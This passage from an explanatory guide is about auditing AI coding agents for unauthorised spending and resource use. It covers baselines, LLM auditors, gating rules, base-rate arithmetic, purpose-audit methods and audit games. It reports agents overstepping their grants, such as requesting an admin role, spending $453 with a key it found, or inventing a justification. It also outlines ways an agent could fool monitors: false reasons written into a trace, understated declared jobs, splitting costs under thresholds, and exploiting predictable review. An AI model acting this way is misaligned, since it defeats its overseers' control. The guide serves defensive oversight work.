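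Slow growth is harder to detect, because the usual remedy for outdated baselines, updating them with recent runs, hides it. Suppose the operator compares each run with the median of the previous 100, and consumption grows by 0.1 per cent per run. Each run will be only about 5 per cent above the baseline, well within normal variation, but consumption will have doubled after 700 runs and grown tenfold after 2,300. The growth monitor that Zhang and colleagues describe in *Persistent Billable State* has the same weakness within a single session.

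A fixed baseline would reveal the growth. If the operator keeps comparing new runs with the original median, the CUSUM rule from the earlier example will typically raise an alarm within about 300 runs, when consumption is up by about a third. But a fixed baseline also raises alarms when the work itself becomes larger, so the operator should use both a fixed and a rolling baseline. The rolling baseline can detect sudden jumps, and the fixed one can show how far consumption has moved since a person last checked it.

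Replacing the fixed baseline should require a reason, such as a new model or longer assignments, and approval from someone other than the agent's everyday user. The log should keep the old baseline, the reason and the approver's name, as it does for a change to a spending cap. Otherwise, anyone who can reset the baseline can make current consumption count as normal.

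## How well do language models audit agent logs?

Someone has to read a trace after every alarm about resource consumption, and staff at a company with 1,000 runs a day can't read many. A language model can do the first reading. An LLM auditor reads another agent's trace and judges whether an action is acceptable, either before or after the action is taken.

### What the auditor receives and returns

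Suppose an auditor had checked Wednesday's request for 40 stories before the gateway sent it. It would have received:

- the task, which is to improve the small model's stories by Friday
- the grant, which allows $500, one GPU, and the commercial model for grading only
- the recent trace, in which the latest stories earned an average grade of 4.1 out of 10
- the pending action, a request on the grading key for 40 new stories.

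The auditor returns a verdict and its reasons, such as "suspicious, because the grant allows this key only for grading and the request asks for new stories".

A language model auditor can compare the wording of a request with the wording of the grant, even if nobody wrote a rule for that kind of breach, whereas a budget counter checks only the cost. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case inside the company in which someone asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing, and the agent tried to assign a role with full administrative control of the account. The auditor blocked the action because the role went far beyond the request.

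### A cheap gate in front of the auditor

Auditing every action is expensive because the auditor has to read part of the trace again each time. In *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, Zhang and colleagues reduce the cost with a gate, a set of simple rules that selects which actions the auditor examines:

1. The agent proposes an action, and the gate compares it with the rules. Some rules look only at the pending action, such as a shell command that matches a certain pattern. Others also need an earlier record, such as sensitive data that the agent read before it tried to send something out.
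2. If no rule matches, the action goes ahead without an audit.
3. If a rule matches, the auditor receives the task, the most recent records and a description of the rule. It labels the action benign, suspicious or malicious.
4. One malicious verdict or three suspicious ones flag the run. The system then blocks the pending action, terminates the agent and keeps the auditor's explanation as an incident report.

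A language model also writes the rules. It starts with one broad rule, which selects every action that can change something or send information out. In each round, it studies examples of missed runs and false alarms, then proposes new rules and new instructions for the auditor. The system accepts a proposal only if it raises the score

*J* = TPR − FPR − λ × *C*/*C*₀.

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of unsafe runs flagged, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of safe runs flagged. *C* is the average number of tokens used to audit a run, and *C*₀ is its value before tuning. The weight λ, set at 0.1, determines how much token use lowers the score. Before tuning, the score was 0.475 − 0.05 − 0.1 = 0.325. After five rounds, it was 0.95 − 0.075 − 0.1 × 15.7/34.3, or about 0.829.

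The test used OpenAgentSafety, a collection of simulated office tasks in which agents work with files, a browser and simulated colleagues, some of whom press for unsafe actions. Zhang and colleagues replayed recorded runs by four older models, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the auditor. They kept only runs that a program and a language model had both labelled clearly safe or clearly unsafe. Removing the borderline cases made the labels more reliable but the test easier. The final test had 81 unsafe and 68 safe runs, all on tasks not used in the tuning.

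| Method | Unsafe runs caught | Safe runs flagged | Audits per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Gate before tuning | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Gate after tuning | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

The tuned gate used 69 per cent fewer tokens than auditing every action and halved the false alarms, but it missed more unsafe runs. At $5 per million input tokens, $0.50 for cached ones and $25 for output, auditing a run would cost about 6 cents with the tuned gate and 18 cents without it.

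The false-alarm rate of 5.9 per cent is uncertain because it is based on only 4 of 68 runs, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 2 to 14 per cent. On a separate validation set of 74 runs, the tuned system caught 78.0 per cent of unsafe runs but flagged 24.2 per cent of safe ones, because it repeatedly judged some harmless runs suspicious. Unfamiliar tasks are unlikely to explain the higher false-alarm rate, since most of the validation tasks were also used in tuning, though with different models doing them.

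Auditing every action caught ten unsafe runs that the tuned system missed. In five of them, the gate let the decisive action through unexamined. These actions were the two unreadable browser clicks, a software upgrade, a call from a Python program and a final report. In the other five, the auditor examined the right actions but judged them too leniently to flag the run.

Some of the successes came from a safety filter rather than the auditor's judgement. The company that provided the auditing model ran the filter, which refused some requests because the trace contained harmful content. Zhang and colleagues counted a refusal as a detection, and 14 of the tuned system's 59 detections depended on one. If refusals were not counted, its detection rate would be at least 55.6 per cent. The exact figure is unknown because the audit stopped at each refusal. Refusals would probably help less with resource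 misuse, since a trace of an agent training an unrelated model may contain nothing that a safety filter would block.

The test covered unsafe workplace actions in general, so none of these results shows how often the system would catch an agent that spent money without authorisation.

### About 73 real cases among 6,000 flags

More than half of the test runs were unsafe, so 59 of the tuned system's 63 flags were correct. A real deployment is likely to have far fewer bad runs. Suppose 100 of 100,000 runs are bad and the rates from the test hold:

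| | Bad runs | Good runs |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 73 | 5,900 |
| Not flagged | 27 | 94,000 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 |

The share of correct flags is 73 / (73 + 5,900), or about 1.2 per cent. When bad events are rare, the false-alarm rate largely determines whether anyone can rely on a flag, as Axelsson (2000) argued about detecting intruders in computer systems.

For half the flags to be correct, the auditor could raise only 73 false alarms in 99,900 safe runs. That is a rate of about 0.07 per cent, some 80 times lower than the measured rate. A tester would need about 4,100 safe runs without a false alarm to show with 95 per cent confidence that an auditor achieves this rate.

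Auditing every action would catch nine more bad runs but add almost 5,900 false alarms, and only 0.7 per cent of all flags would be correct. With the tuned system's rates from the validation set, that share would be 0.3 per cent.

Checking flags can easily cost more than running the audits. At ten minutes per flag, people would spend about 1,000 hours checking the tuned system's flags, or more than 13 hours for each bad run found, while the tokens to audit all 100,000 runs would cost about $6,000. The score *J* does not reflect the cost of checking flags, because it gives a percentage point of false alarms the same weight as a percentage point of detections. An operator with few bad runs should give false alarms much more weight when tuning.

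A second check can help if its errors are independent of the auditor's. Suppose such a check has the same error rates as the auditor and examines only the flagged runs. It would leave 53 bad runs and about 350 good ones flagged, so 13 per cent of the remaining flags would be correct, but the two checks together would miss nearly half the bad runs. Two language models that read the same trace will often make the same mistake, so a better second check would use other evidence, such as a bill or a list of permitted credentials.

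### Catching more by flagging more

The trade-off between misses and false alarms also appears across models. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models as auditors on 1,505 pairs of responses. Both responses in a pair answered the same request, but only one contained misbehaviour. The misbehaviour included breaking safety or permission rules, giving in to a misleading hint, and exploiting a loophole in how success was measured. Models that missed less tended to raise more false alarms, with a correlation of −0.54.

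The wording of the auditor's instructions also mattered. Yang and colleagues asked for a plain yes or no in one version and for quoted evidence in another:

| Auditor | Missed, yes or no | Missed, with evidence | False alarms, yes or no | False alarms, with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36% | 25% | 32% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17% | 13% | 41% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15% | 7% | 36% | 58% |
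| Qwen3-14B | 30% | 20% | 39% | 36% |

All four models missed less when they had to quote evidence, but three of them also raised many more false alarms. Yang and colleagues suggest that requiring evidence makes models more likely to read too much into harmless text. This creates a trade-off for operators, because quoted evidence also makes flags quick to check.

These models are old by the standards of late 2026, and current ones may do better, but one finding about training may hold for longer. When Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to recognise insecure code, the share of insecure code it missed fell from 14.8 to 0.3 per cent, but the share of gamed coding tasks it missed rose from 43.3 to 89.9 per cent. An auditor trained on past cases of stolen keys therefore cannot be relied on to find diverted GPU time.

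### What developers report about their own agents

Anthropic and OpenAI both use auditors to approve the actions of coding agents, and both have published results from inside their companies. They measured errors on single actions, so their figures can't be used directly in a calculation about whole runs.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-stage auditor. A fast filter first makes a yes-or-no decision, with a bias towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, the same model re-examines it, this time reasoning before it decides. In a sample of 10,000 real tool calls by employees' agents, the filter alone blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless actions. With the second stage, this fell to 0.4 per cent.

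The second look also let more bad actions through. On 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, the filter alone missed 6.6 per cent and the full system missed 17 per cent. With so few cases, the full system's true miss rate could be between about 9 and 30 per cent.

At an error rate of 0.4 per cent, an agent that made 200 calls would have a 55 per cent chance of at least one wrongful block if errors were independent (1 − 0.996²⁰⁰). The software company Gusto has found at least one block in about 10 per cent of its sessions, according to Anthropic, but nobody has published how many of those blocks were correct.

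In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the auditor identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission for the action. For example, "clean up the PR" does not authorise an agent to overwrite the project's history. Similarly, "get the stories done by Friday" does not authorise it to use a second GPU. Permission with explicit limits should be easier to judge, but none of these tests gave the auditor a written budget.

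The miss rate may be far higher than 17 per cent when permission is vague. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test with deliberately ambiguous requests, in which Anthropic's system let through 115 of the 142 actions it should have blocked. The exact figure is uncertain because this account is second-hand and a language model supplied the labels, with some human checking.

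OpenAI's auditor reviews only actions that cross the boundary of the agent's sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its internal use with 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The auditor approved 713 of the remaining 720 and refused 7. After four of the refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. In a separate test, the auditor refused 90.3 per cent of invented cases of overreach.

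This design suits actions that could damage something outside the sandbox, but it would miss some resource misuse. For example, an agent could train an unrelated model on its own GPU without crossing the sandbox boundary. Anthropic's system has a similar gap, because it lets agents edit files inside the project without an audit. Operators worried about spending should also send the auditor any action that starts a long or expensive job, wherever it runs.

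OpenAI (2026) also uses a triage agent, which reads a coding agent's log when a security tool reports something unusual on an employee's computer. The log includes the original request, tool calls, approvals and blocked connections. The triage agent helps the security team separate expected behaviour and honest mistakes from cases that need escalation. Running the security tool first makes sense when misuse is rare, because the triage agent then examines only runs that already look suspicious. OpenAI gives no error rates for the triage agent.

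People are an unreliable standard of comparison. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one routine approval request in each session with an obviously dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6 per cent of these commands, while the auditor blocked 89 per cent of them. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

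Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had no projects of their own at risk. The decline still matters for anyone who plans to have people check every flag, because a reviewer who sees about 80 false alarms for each real case may well start to dismiss every flag.

### What can mislead an auditor

An agent can mislead its auditor, deliberately or not, by writing a persuasive but false reason for a purchase in the trace. Anthropic therefore gives its auditor only the user's messages and the agent's commands, leaving out the agent's prose and all tool results. Adding the omitted text made the auditor worse at recognising overreach. When Anthropic removed the user's messages too, the auditor missed the least overreach but blocked actions that users had clearly requested.

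Zhang and colleagues instead kept the agent's reasoning, but they report no test of an auditor without it. For a quick decision about a payment, the commands and the grant are usually safer evidence than the reasoning. An investigator with more time can also read the reasoning and check it against what the agent did.

Web pages, files and messages in the trace can also contain hostile text meant to influence the auditor. Removing tool results keeps most of this text out, but it also hides where the agent got its information. If an agent cancels a job that the user never named, Anthropic's auditor can't determine whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

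In a long trace, an auditor that receives only recent records may miss a pattern that builds up slowly. Ten unrelated training jobs at $4 each could look unremarkable individually but cost $40 together. The auditor should therefore receive the full grant every time, and running totals from the ledger as well as recent actions.

In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described how a model for long tasks failed during internal use in ways the company's earlier tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access and added monitoring of whole runs before restoring limited use. By October, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) described several layers of monitoring for the company's own agents: probes that read a model's internal signals, then a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally a human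 response.

### From a question to a stop

With about 80 false alarms for every real case, an operator can't stop every run that an auditor flags. But some responses are cheap enough to use on weak evidence. A response is worthwhile if

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*.

Here *p* is the probability that the run is bad, *L* is the loss that the response prevents if it is, and *C* is the cost of the response if the run is good. The response therefore pays when *p* is greater than *C* / (*C* + *L*). Suppose a bad run would waste another $200 and that any of four responses would prevent the whole loss. With invented costs, the thresholds are:

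| Response | Cost if the run is good | Worthwhile when *p* exceeds | Evidence that could justify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the engineer | $2 | 1% | One flag from the auditor |
| Hold the next payment | $10 | 5% | A flag and an independent warning from another record |
| Freeze the credential | $25 | 11% | A logged use that the grant does not allow |
| Stop the run | $100 | 33% | A confirmed breach that continues by another route |

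A flag from the tuned system has a 1.2 per cent chance of being right, which is just enough to justify asking a question, but a flag from auditing every action doesn't meet that threshold. If a second, independent check agrees with the tuned system's flag and that chance rises to 13 per cent, the operator could hold a payment or freeze a credential, but should not yet stop the run.

A request for the user's approval should quote the pending charge and the relevant line of the grant, because a bare request is easy to approve without thinking. The approval should also apply narrowly. In OpenAI's coding agent, for example, a user can approve a single retry of the exact action the auditor refused, and the auditor checks the retry too. OpenAI reports timeouts separately from refusals, because a timeout does not mean the auditor found anything wrong.

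Holding a payment is appropriate when the auditor can't connect a charge to the task and a separate record also looks wrong, for example because it shows an unusually high total. The agent can continue with work that costs nothing while someone investigates. If there is a good explanation, the operator releases the payment, and the hold has only caused a delay.

Freezing a credential requires evidence about that credential. Wednesday's log entry would be enough, because it contains the grading key's fingerprint, the request for stories and the condition that the key is for grading only. Anyone can check these facts without trusting the auditor's opinion. A freeze also works if someone has stolen the key. A freeze is more disruptive when several runs share one key, because all of them lose access.

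Stopping the run is justified if the agent looks for another key after a freeze, or if the possible loss is much larger than $200. A 1 per cent chance of losing $10,000 is enough to justify a stop that costs $100, so a single flag could be enough. Signs that an agent is entering another organisation's systems also justify a stop.

Repeated refusals can also justify a stop. Anthropic halts the agent and asks a person after three refusals in a row or 20 in total, and ends the run if nobody is available to ask. A fixed total suits short sessions better than long ones, because an auditor with a false-alarm rate of 0.4 per cent would wrongly refuse 20 of every 5,000 harmless calls on average. For long runs, the operator should instead count refusals over a recent stretch of calls. The harness should also save the agent's work before any stop, so that the engineer can resume a good run. If this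 reduced the cost of a wrongful stop from $100 to $20, stopping would be worthwhile at a probability of 9 per cent instead of 33.

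## How can sanctioned and unsanctioned use be told apart when they look the same?

Spending is hardest to judge when a careful agent might have made the same charge. On Thursday at 9 a.m., the coding agent starts another 12-hour training job on its rented GPU. The job costs $36, the same as Wednesday's, and the budget easily covers it. The log shows that the agent ran the script train.py on the folder data_v2.

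The agent may be testing whether a lower learning rate (smaller adjustments to the model at each step) produces better stories. It may have lost track of Wednesday's job and be repeating it. Or it may be training an unrelated model. Only training the unrelated model is unauthorised, since a mistaken retry wastes money but still serves the assigned task. The bill, the gateway log and the GPU's power draw could be identical in all three cases.

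A doctor can open a patient's record to treat the patient or out of curiosity, and the access log looks the same either way. Hospitals faced this problem long before AI agents were in use, so much of the formal work on auditing the purpose of access concerns medical records.

### Comparing the log with the best plan

An action is for a purpose if somebody chose it while planning to achieve that purpose, according to Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2011), in *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies*. An auditor can't observe the planning, so their method reconstructs it. The auditor lists the possible situations, the actions available in each, the probability of each outcome, and a score for how well each action serves the purpose. (Mathematicians call this a Markov decision process.) The auditor then calculates which plans have the highest expected score and discards any that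 contain unnecessary steps. The logged actions break a rule that permits only this purpose if

*L* ∩ *B* = ∅.

Here *L* is the set of behaviours that could have produced the log, and *B* is the set that a best plan could produce. The formula means the two sets share no behaviours.

In an example from Tschantz and colleagues, a doctor takes an X-ray and can send it for a further test at a private practice that he owns. The X-ray alone is enough for a diagnosis in 90 per cent of cases. In the rest, the further test succeeds 80 per cent of the time. If the doctor sends an X-ray that already showed the diagnosis, he has broken the rule, because no best plan for treatment includes that step. If he sends an unclear X-ray, the log fits both a plan for treatment and a plan for making money from referrals, so he has what they call "tenable deniability". The method can therefore prove that someone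 broke such a rule, but not that they followed it.

The coding agent's job is a poor fit for this method because exploratory work has no single correct plan. The auditor needs to know how likely each action is to succeed, but nobody knows that before the agent runs the experiment. The verdict on the agent would therefore depend on the estimates of whoever built the auditor's model. Suppose better stories are worth $200 to the team and the job costs $36. An engineer who gives the lower learning rate a 30 per cent chance of working would expect a gain of $60 and approve the job. A colleague who puts the chance at 5 per cent would expect a gain of $10 and call it a waste.

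The method works better when the task has a clear end. If the engineer had asked for an average grade of 6 and Wednesday's model had reached it, another training job would be unnecessary. But the method would flag a mistaken retry as readily as a job that trains an unrelated model. Tschantz and colleagues acknowledge that their standard is too strict for people who plan honestly but badly. They add that these false alarms at least show where someone could plan better, which would also help an operator who pays for retries.

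### Replaying the log against a process

An auditor does not need to calculate the best plan if the organisation has written down how the work should proceed. In Petković, Prandi and Zannone's *Purpose Control* (2011), each purpose corresponds to a process, such as the steps for treating a patient. Each log entry names a task and the case it belongs to, such as one patient's treatment. An algorithm replays each case's entries in order, tracks which tasks could come next, and reports any entry that the process does not allow.

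In one example, a cardiologist looking for clinical trial candidates claims to be opening records for treatment, because the system would otherwise show him only patients who had consented to research. Each request is valid by itself. But treatment starts with a visit to a general practitioner, and these new cases start with the cardiologist, so replaying the log against the treatment process fails at the first entry.

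One staff member would struggle to fake a whole case, because colleagues have to perform some of the steps. A coding agent could do it alone if it prepares the data, trains the model and grades the results itself. It could put an unrelated model through the same steps, and every log entry would pass the replay. The operator can make this harder by assigning one step to a system the agent doesn't control, such as a separate grading service.

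The process also has to allow repeated training, or it would forbid useful experiments. If it requires grading between training jobs, the replay would catch a retry that started before anyone had graded Wednesday's model. But if the agent had graded that model first, the replay could not distinguish between Thursday's three possible explanations.

Recent work applies process checks to AI agents. *AgentLTL* (2026) expresses procedures as logical rules about the order of tool calls, and gives an example in which two runs reach the same answer by different routes. *Agent Behavior Mining* (2026) checked 371 cases from a coffee-shop example against a specification. The order-taking agent did not calculate the total, and the barista agent skipped its time estimate and then remade an item, a step that was not in the specification.

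Such departures are weak evidence of a different purpose, because agents often skip steps while doing the assigned task. In a benchmark based on checks of business customers, *One Step at a Time* (2026) reports that agents reached 31 to 49 per cent of their correct answers without using any of the prescribed verification tools. The paper's remedy is a server that reveals the next instruction only after the agent reports finishing the current one. This made every model follow the procedure more closely, but it reduced well-supported correct answers on branching tasks that required looking ahead. Research is a branching task, so the same restriction would probably hurt the coding agent's work.

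Operators without a written process can derive one from past traces. The method in *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) does this in milliseconds, using only examples of good runs. But like TraceAegis, it could flag a legitimate experiment that resembles no past run.

### Looking for a recorded reason

An auditor can look for another record that explains the charge instead of checking the order of events. *Explanation-Based Auditing* (Fabbri and LeFevre, 2011) applied this approach to a week of access logs from the University of Michigan's hospitals, about 4.5 million entries. An explanation is a chain of database records that connects the patient to the employee. For example, "Alice had an appointment with Dr Dave" explains why Dr Dave opened Alice's record. The same template, with other patients and doctors, can explain thousands of other accesses.

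A few simple templates explained 90 per cent of accesses, but mostly because one of them counted any repeat access as explained. The templates based on appointments, visits and documents explained only about 11 per cent of first accesses. Three-quarters of the patients concerned had some event on record, but the events usually named the doctor and not the nurses who worked with the doctor. Fabbri and LeFevre inferred teams from which employees opened the same records. With these teams added, the templates explained over 94 per cent of all accesses.

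Adding records can also produce false explanations. One test mixed the real log with an equal number of random pairs of employees and patients. With one level of team grouping, about 93 per cent of the first accesses that the method explained were real. Adding laboratory, medication and radiology records lowered this to 66 per cent. Random pairs are an easy test, because an employee who snoops may well choose a patient from their own department.

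For the training job, the auditor would look for records that connect data_v2 and the resulting model to the stories. The three explanations should leave different records:

| Record | Useful experiment | Mistaken retry | Unrelated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings, compared with Wednesday's | One or two differ | Identical | Probably many differ |
| Training data | Stories | The same stories | Something else |
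| Plan entry before the job | Names the change to test | Missing, or a copy of Wednesday's | Missing or false |
| Use of the trained model | The agent grades its stories | The agent may grade them again | The agent never grades its stories |

This suits exploratory work better than the other two methods because it doesn't require a correct plan. The auditor needs only a specific connection between the job and the task. A general one, such as "The agent was training a model, and the task involves training a model", would explain all three cases. The repeat-access template has the same weakness, because one unauthorised job would explain every later job like it.

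A missing record is ambiguous too. Many of the accesses that Fabbri and LeFevre could not explain came from nurses who help with intravenous lines throughout the hospital. The available data did not record their reasons. An agent that tries a promising idea without writing it down would look just as suspicious.

### Two warning signs and a 2 per cent probability

Suppose the auditor finds two warning signs: nobody has used the model Thursday's job produced, and the agent's plan has no entry for the job. How likely is it that the agent was training an unrelated model?

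Bayes' rule combines such evidence with the probability before the auditor saw it, known as the prior. Assume that 1 in 1,000 additional training jobs is for an unrelated model. Assume also that the output goes unused in 95 per cent of unrelated jobs and 30 per cent of legitimate ones, since many experiments fail. The plan entry is missing in 70 per cent of unrelated jobs and 10 per cent of legitimate ones. All these figures are invented. For a million jobs, they give:

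| | Unrelated jobs | Legitimate jobs, including retries |
|---|---|---|
| All jobs | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| Output unused | 950 | 299,700 |
| Output unused and plan entry missing | 665 | 29,970 |

The probability is 665 / (665 + 29,970), or about 2.2 per cent. In terms of odds, the calculation is

(1 / 999) × (0.95 / 0.30) × (0.70 / 0.10) ≈ 0.022.

A job that shows both signs is about 22 times as likely to be unrelated as a job picked at random, but about 98 per cent of such jobs are legitimate.

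Multiplying the two ratios assumes that the signs are independent within each group. For example, legitimate jobs with an unused output must be no more likely than other legitimate jobs to lack a plan entry. That is doubtful, because an agent that repeats a job by mistake may neither plan the repeat nor use its output. If both signs appeared in 8 per cent of legitimate jobs instead of 3, the probability would fall to 0.8 per cent.

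The prior, meaning the share of all jobs that are unrelated, matters just as much. If 1 job in 100 were unrelated, the same signs would give an 18 per cent probability that a job showing them is unrelated. If 1 in 10,000 were, the probability would be 0.2 per cent. Operators can estimate how often legitimate jobs show each sign by checking a sample from their own logs. They will find it much harder to estimate this for unrelated jobs because they will have few confirmed cases.

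It also takes time to learn that an output is unused, and by then the $36 has been spent, so asking the engineer can only prevent later losses. If answering costs $2 of the engineer's time and the probability of misuse is 2.2 per cent, asking is worthwhile only if it could prevent about $90 of further misuse.

One sign that is very rare in legitimate work would help more than several common ones. For example, the log might contain a fingerprint of the training data that matches none of the task's datasets. If such a mismatch occurs in 90 per cent of unrelated jobs and 1 per cent of legitimate ones, adding it to the other two signs would raise the probability that a job is unrelated to 67 per cent. This again assumes that the signs are independent, and the logger has to record the fingerprint before anyone suspects a problem.

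### Creating the evidence in advance

The most direct way to create such evidence is to write a narrower grant. Under a grant to "train only the story-writing model, only on these two datasets", training on anything else breaks a stated condition, so the auditor does not have to infer the agent's purpose. Tschantz and colleagues make a similar point about the doctor with a private practice. His motive is so hard to establish that many hospitals would either forbid him to refer patients to himself or require a second opinion.

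Software can narrow permissions for each request. In *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026), a control layer turns the user's request into a certificate of what the user wants. It uses the certificate to remove tools and reject calls that the request doesn't justify, and it cannot give the agent new permissions. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) describes a related system, PAUTH, in which each service checks that the values in a call follow from the user's task. In tests with mock services and synthetic data, PAUTH accepted every legitimate task and rejected every adversarial call. It would be harder to apply to the coding agent, because the request "make the stories better" doesn't determine values such as the learning rate.

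For work that cannot be specified so closely, the operator can require the agent to state its expectations before it spends. Thursday's declaration might read: "Repeat Wednesday's job with half the learning rate and the same stories. This should take about 12 GPU-hours and cost about $36. Then grade 50 new stories and keep the better model." The gateway would store this in the append-only log before letting the job start, so the agent could not change its reason to fit the result.

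The expected cost is useful even if it is only roughly right. If a job that should take 12 hours takes 20, the auditor has a specific discrepancy to investigate, even though the total is far below the cap. Bai and colleagues found that models forecast their own token use badly, so estimates are less reliable for model calls than for GPU rent. An agent could also declare $60 for a $36 job to leave room for unauthorised spending, so the operator should compare declared and actual costs over many jobs.

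Requiring a reason for everything would be impractical. Fabbri and LeFevre rejected the idea for doctors because of the burden. An agent can write reasons quickly, but a person or program still has to check them. The operator could require a reason for any expense above $20, and whenever smaller expenses since the last stated reason add up to $20. Without the running total, an agent could avoid the rule by splitting a large job into small ones.

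Separate credentials for each task also help. If the agent maintains a product-review classifier as well as the story model, it should have one key for each. A job that trains on reviews but uses the story key then violates the grant. But some expenses serve two tasks. Tschantz and colleagues describe a man in Philadelphia who has a business meeting in New York and a lecture in Washington. He would drive to either one alone, but he has to fly to attend both. Each flight depends on both events, so asking what he would have done without one of them doesn't settle who should pay. The operator should decide beforehand how to split the cost of shared jobs.

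Finally, the agent should need approval to change the scope of its work, for example to use a new dataset or train another kind of model. The approval becomes a new version of the grant, much as a new payment mandate would cover a new kind of purchase. Ordinary experiments within the scope would not need further approval.

### Invented reasons and routine approvals

An agent can invent a reason, as the model in the test-currency case did when it treated a stranger's funds as "effectively abandoned". People who approve many requests can also start approving them without reading them, as Anthropic's testers did. Declarations and approvals may therefore seem to add only paperwork that a misbehaving agent can complete as well as any other.

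But the auditor can check a declaration against records of what happens next. Thursday's declaration commits the agent to one changed setting, the same data, about 12 hours of computing and 50 graded stories. The auditor can check these against the settings file, the data fingerprint, the bill and the grading service's log. These records should come from outside the agent. The agent's own statement that it graded 50 stories is not enough, because, as *One Step at a Time* warns, a model can behave as if it had completed a procedure that it never ran.

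The auditor should check whether the agent carried out the experiment, not whether the experiment succeeded. Tschantz and colleagues stress that an action can be for a purpose even if it never achieves that purpose. If the lower learning rate produces worse stories and the agent discards the model, the declaration was still true.

Declarations would also make missing plan entries more informative. If the rule cut the share of legitimate jobs without an entry from 10 to 0.5 per cent, and 70 per cent of unrelated jobs still lacked one, a job showing the two warning signs from the earlier example would have a 31 per cent probability of being unrelated, instead of 2 per cent. If agents learned to write false entries, so that only 20 per cent of unrelated jobs lacked one, the probability would be 11 per cent, but the false entries could then be checked.

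A careful agent could still pass the checks by running a genuine two-hour experiment, declaring it as a 12-hour job and using the other ten hours for something else. The auditor could rerun declared jobs with the recorded settings to see how long they take. Rerunning a job takes as much compute as the job itself, so this makes sense only for a small sample.

Approvals are less likely to become routine if the agent has to ask only about changes of scope, such as training on 20,000 product reviews.

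### When the grant is unclear

Sometimes the auditor knows what the agent did but not whether anyone had allowed it. In *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user describes how a coding agent reached the limit of a paid subscription and then wrote a program that spent $453 in one day using a separately billed key. The key was in the agent's working folder because the user's application needed it. After long experience with a different agent, the user had assumed that agents stop and ask before they spend money. This is one user's unverified account, but the assumption is probably common.

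The user clearly had not intended the spending, but leaving the key in the agent's working folder may have made it look like something the agent was meant to use. The safest general rule is that a grant covers only the channels it names, so it does not cover a key the agent happens to find. Operators should state that rule in every grant and not expect agents to infer it.

Some cases will remain unclear even with that rule. Suppose the coding agent trains a small model to grade stories because the commercial grader is expensive. The grant allows it to use the GPU "to improve the story-writing model", which might or might not include building a grader. Data protection authorities deal with a similar problem when a company wants to use personal data for a new purpose. *The GDPR fundamental principles*, from the Swedish authority IMY, lists questions for judging whether the new purpose is compatible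 with the original one. They cover the connection between the two purposes, what the people concerned could reasonably expect, how sensitive the data is, the possible consequences, and what safeguards exist.

These questions concern personal data, but most of them also apply to spending. An engineer could reasonably expect an agent to train a grader, since this is closely connected to the task, uses a machine the agent already has, and might cost $10. In the subscription case, the spending was also connected to the user's work, but someone who pays for a subscription would not expect a separate bill for $453.

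The engineer who wrote the grant should interpret it, preferably before learning how the job turned out. An engineer who has just seen that the job produced much better stories may be inclined to say it was always allowed. The auditor should record the case as unclear rather than as a breach. The engineer should clarify the grant for future jobs but leave the old version unchanged, because editing it would make it look as if the agent had known whether the job was allowed.

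### Choosing which runs people read

Automatic checks can settle many questions about channel and amount, but they leave some questions about purpose for people to answer. For medical and financial privacy rules, *Privacy through Accountability* describes an algorithm that checks conditions such as timing automatically and lists the rest, including those about purposes and beliefs, for someone to check by other means. That list can be long. Even if templates explain 94 per cent of the accesses in the Michigan log, they leave about 270,000 unexplained in a single week.

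If reviewers always read the most expensive runs, an agent or attacker who knows this can misuse the cheaper ones. Blocki, Christin and colleagues (2013), in *Audit Games*, treat the choice as a game between an auditor with limited time and an adversary who knows the auditor's strategy. The auditor chooses the probability of inspecting each target, and the adversary then picks the target with the highest expected gain:

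*p* × (*A* − *x*) + (1 − *p*) × *U*.

Here *p* is the probability of an audit, *A* is the adversary's gain if the auditor inspects the target, *U* is the gain if not, and *x* is the punishment.

Suppose a reviewer has time to read about either a $36 training job or a $12 batch of model calls. An audit recovers the full amount, so *A* is zero, and there is no punishment yet:

| Chance of auditing the $36 job | Chance of auditing the $12 batch | More profitable target | Expected gain from misuse |
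|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | The batch | $12 |
| 50% | 50% | The job | $18 |
| 75% | 25% | Both equal | $9 |

The 75/25 split leaves the adversary with the least to gain. The reviewer can publish these odds without helping the adversary, as long as nobody can predict the individual choices. A punishment equivalent to losing $12 would change the best split to about 67/33 and reduce the adversary's expected gain to $4.

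Punishment also has drawbacks for the auditor. Blocki and colleagues give the example of a hospital where heavy fines create a bad atmosphere and reduce productivity. For an agent, the equivalent might be losing permissions after a breach, which would also slow its legitimate work. It is uncertain whether agents would respond to such a threat. A retry loop would not, although a person who plants hidden instructions might. The reviewer should therefore also read some runs chosen at random. If 300 random runs contain no misuse, the operator can be about 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 1 per cent, assuming the reviewer would have recognised any misuse.

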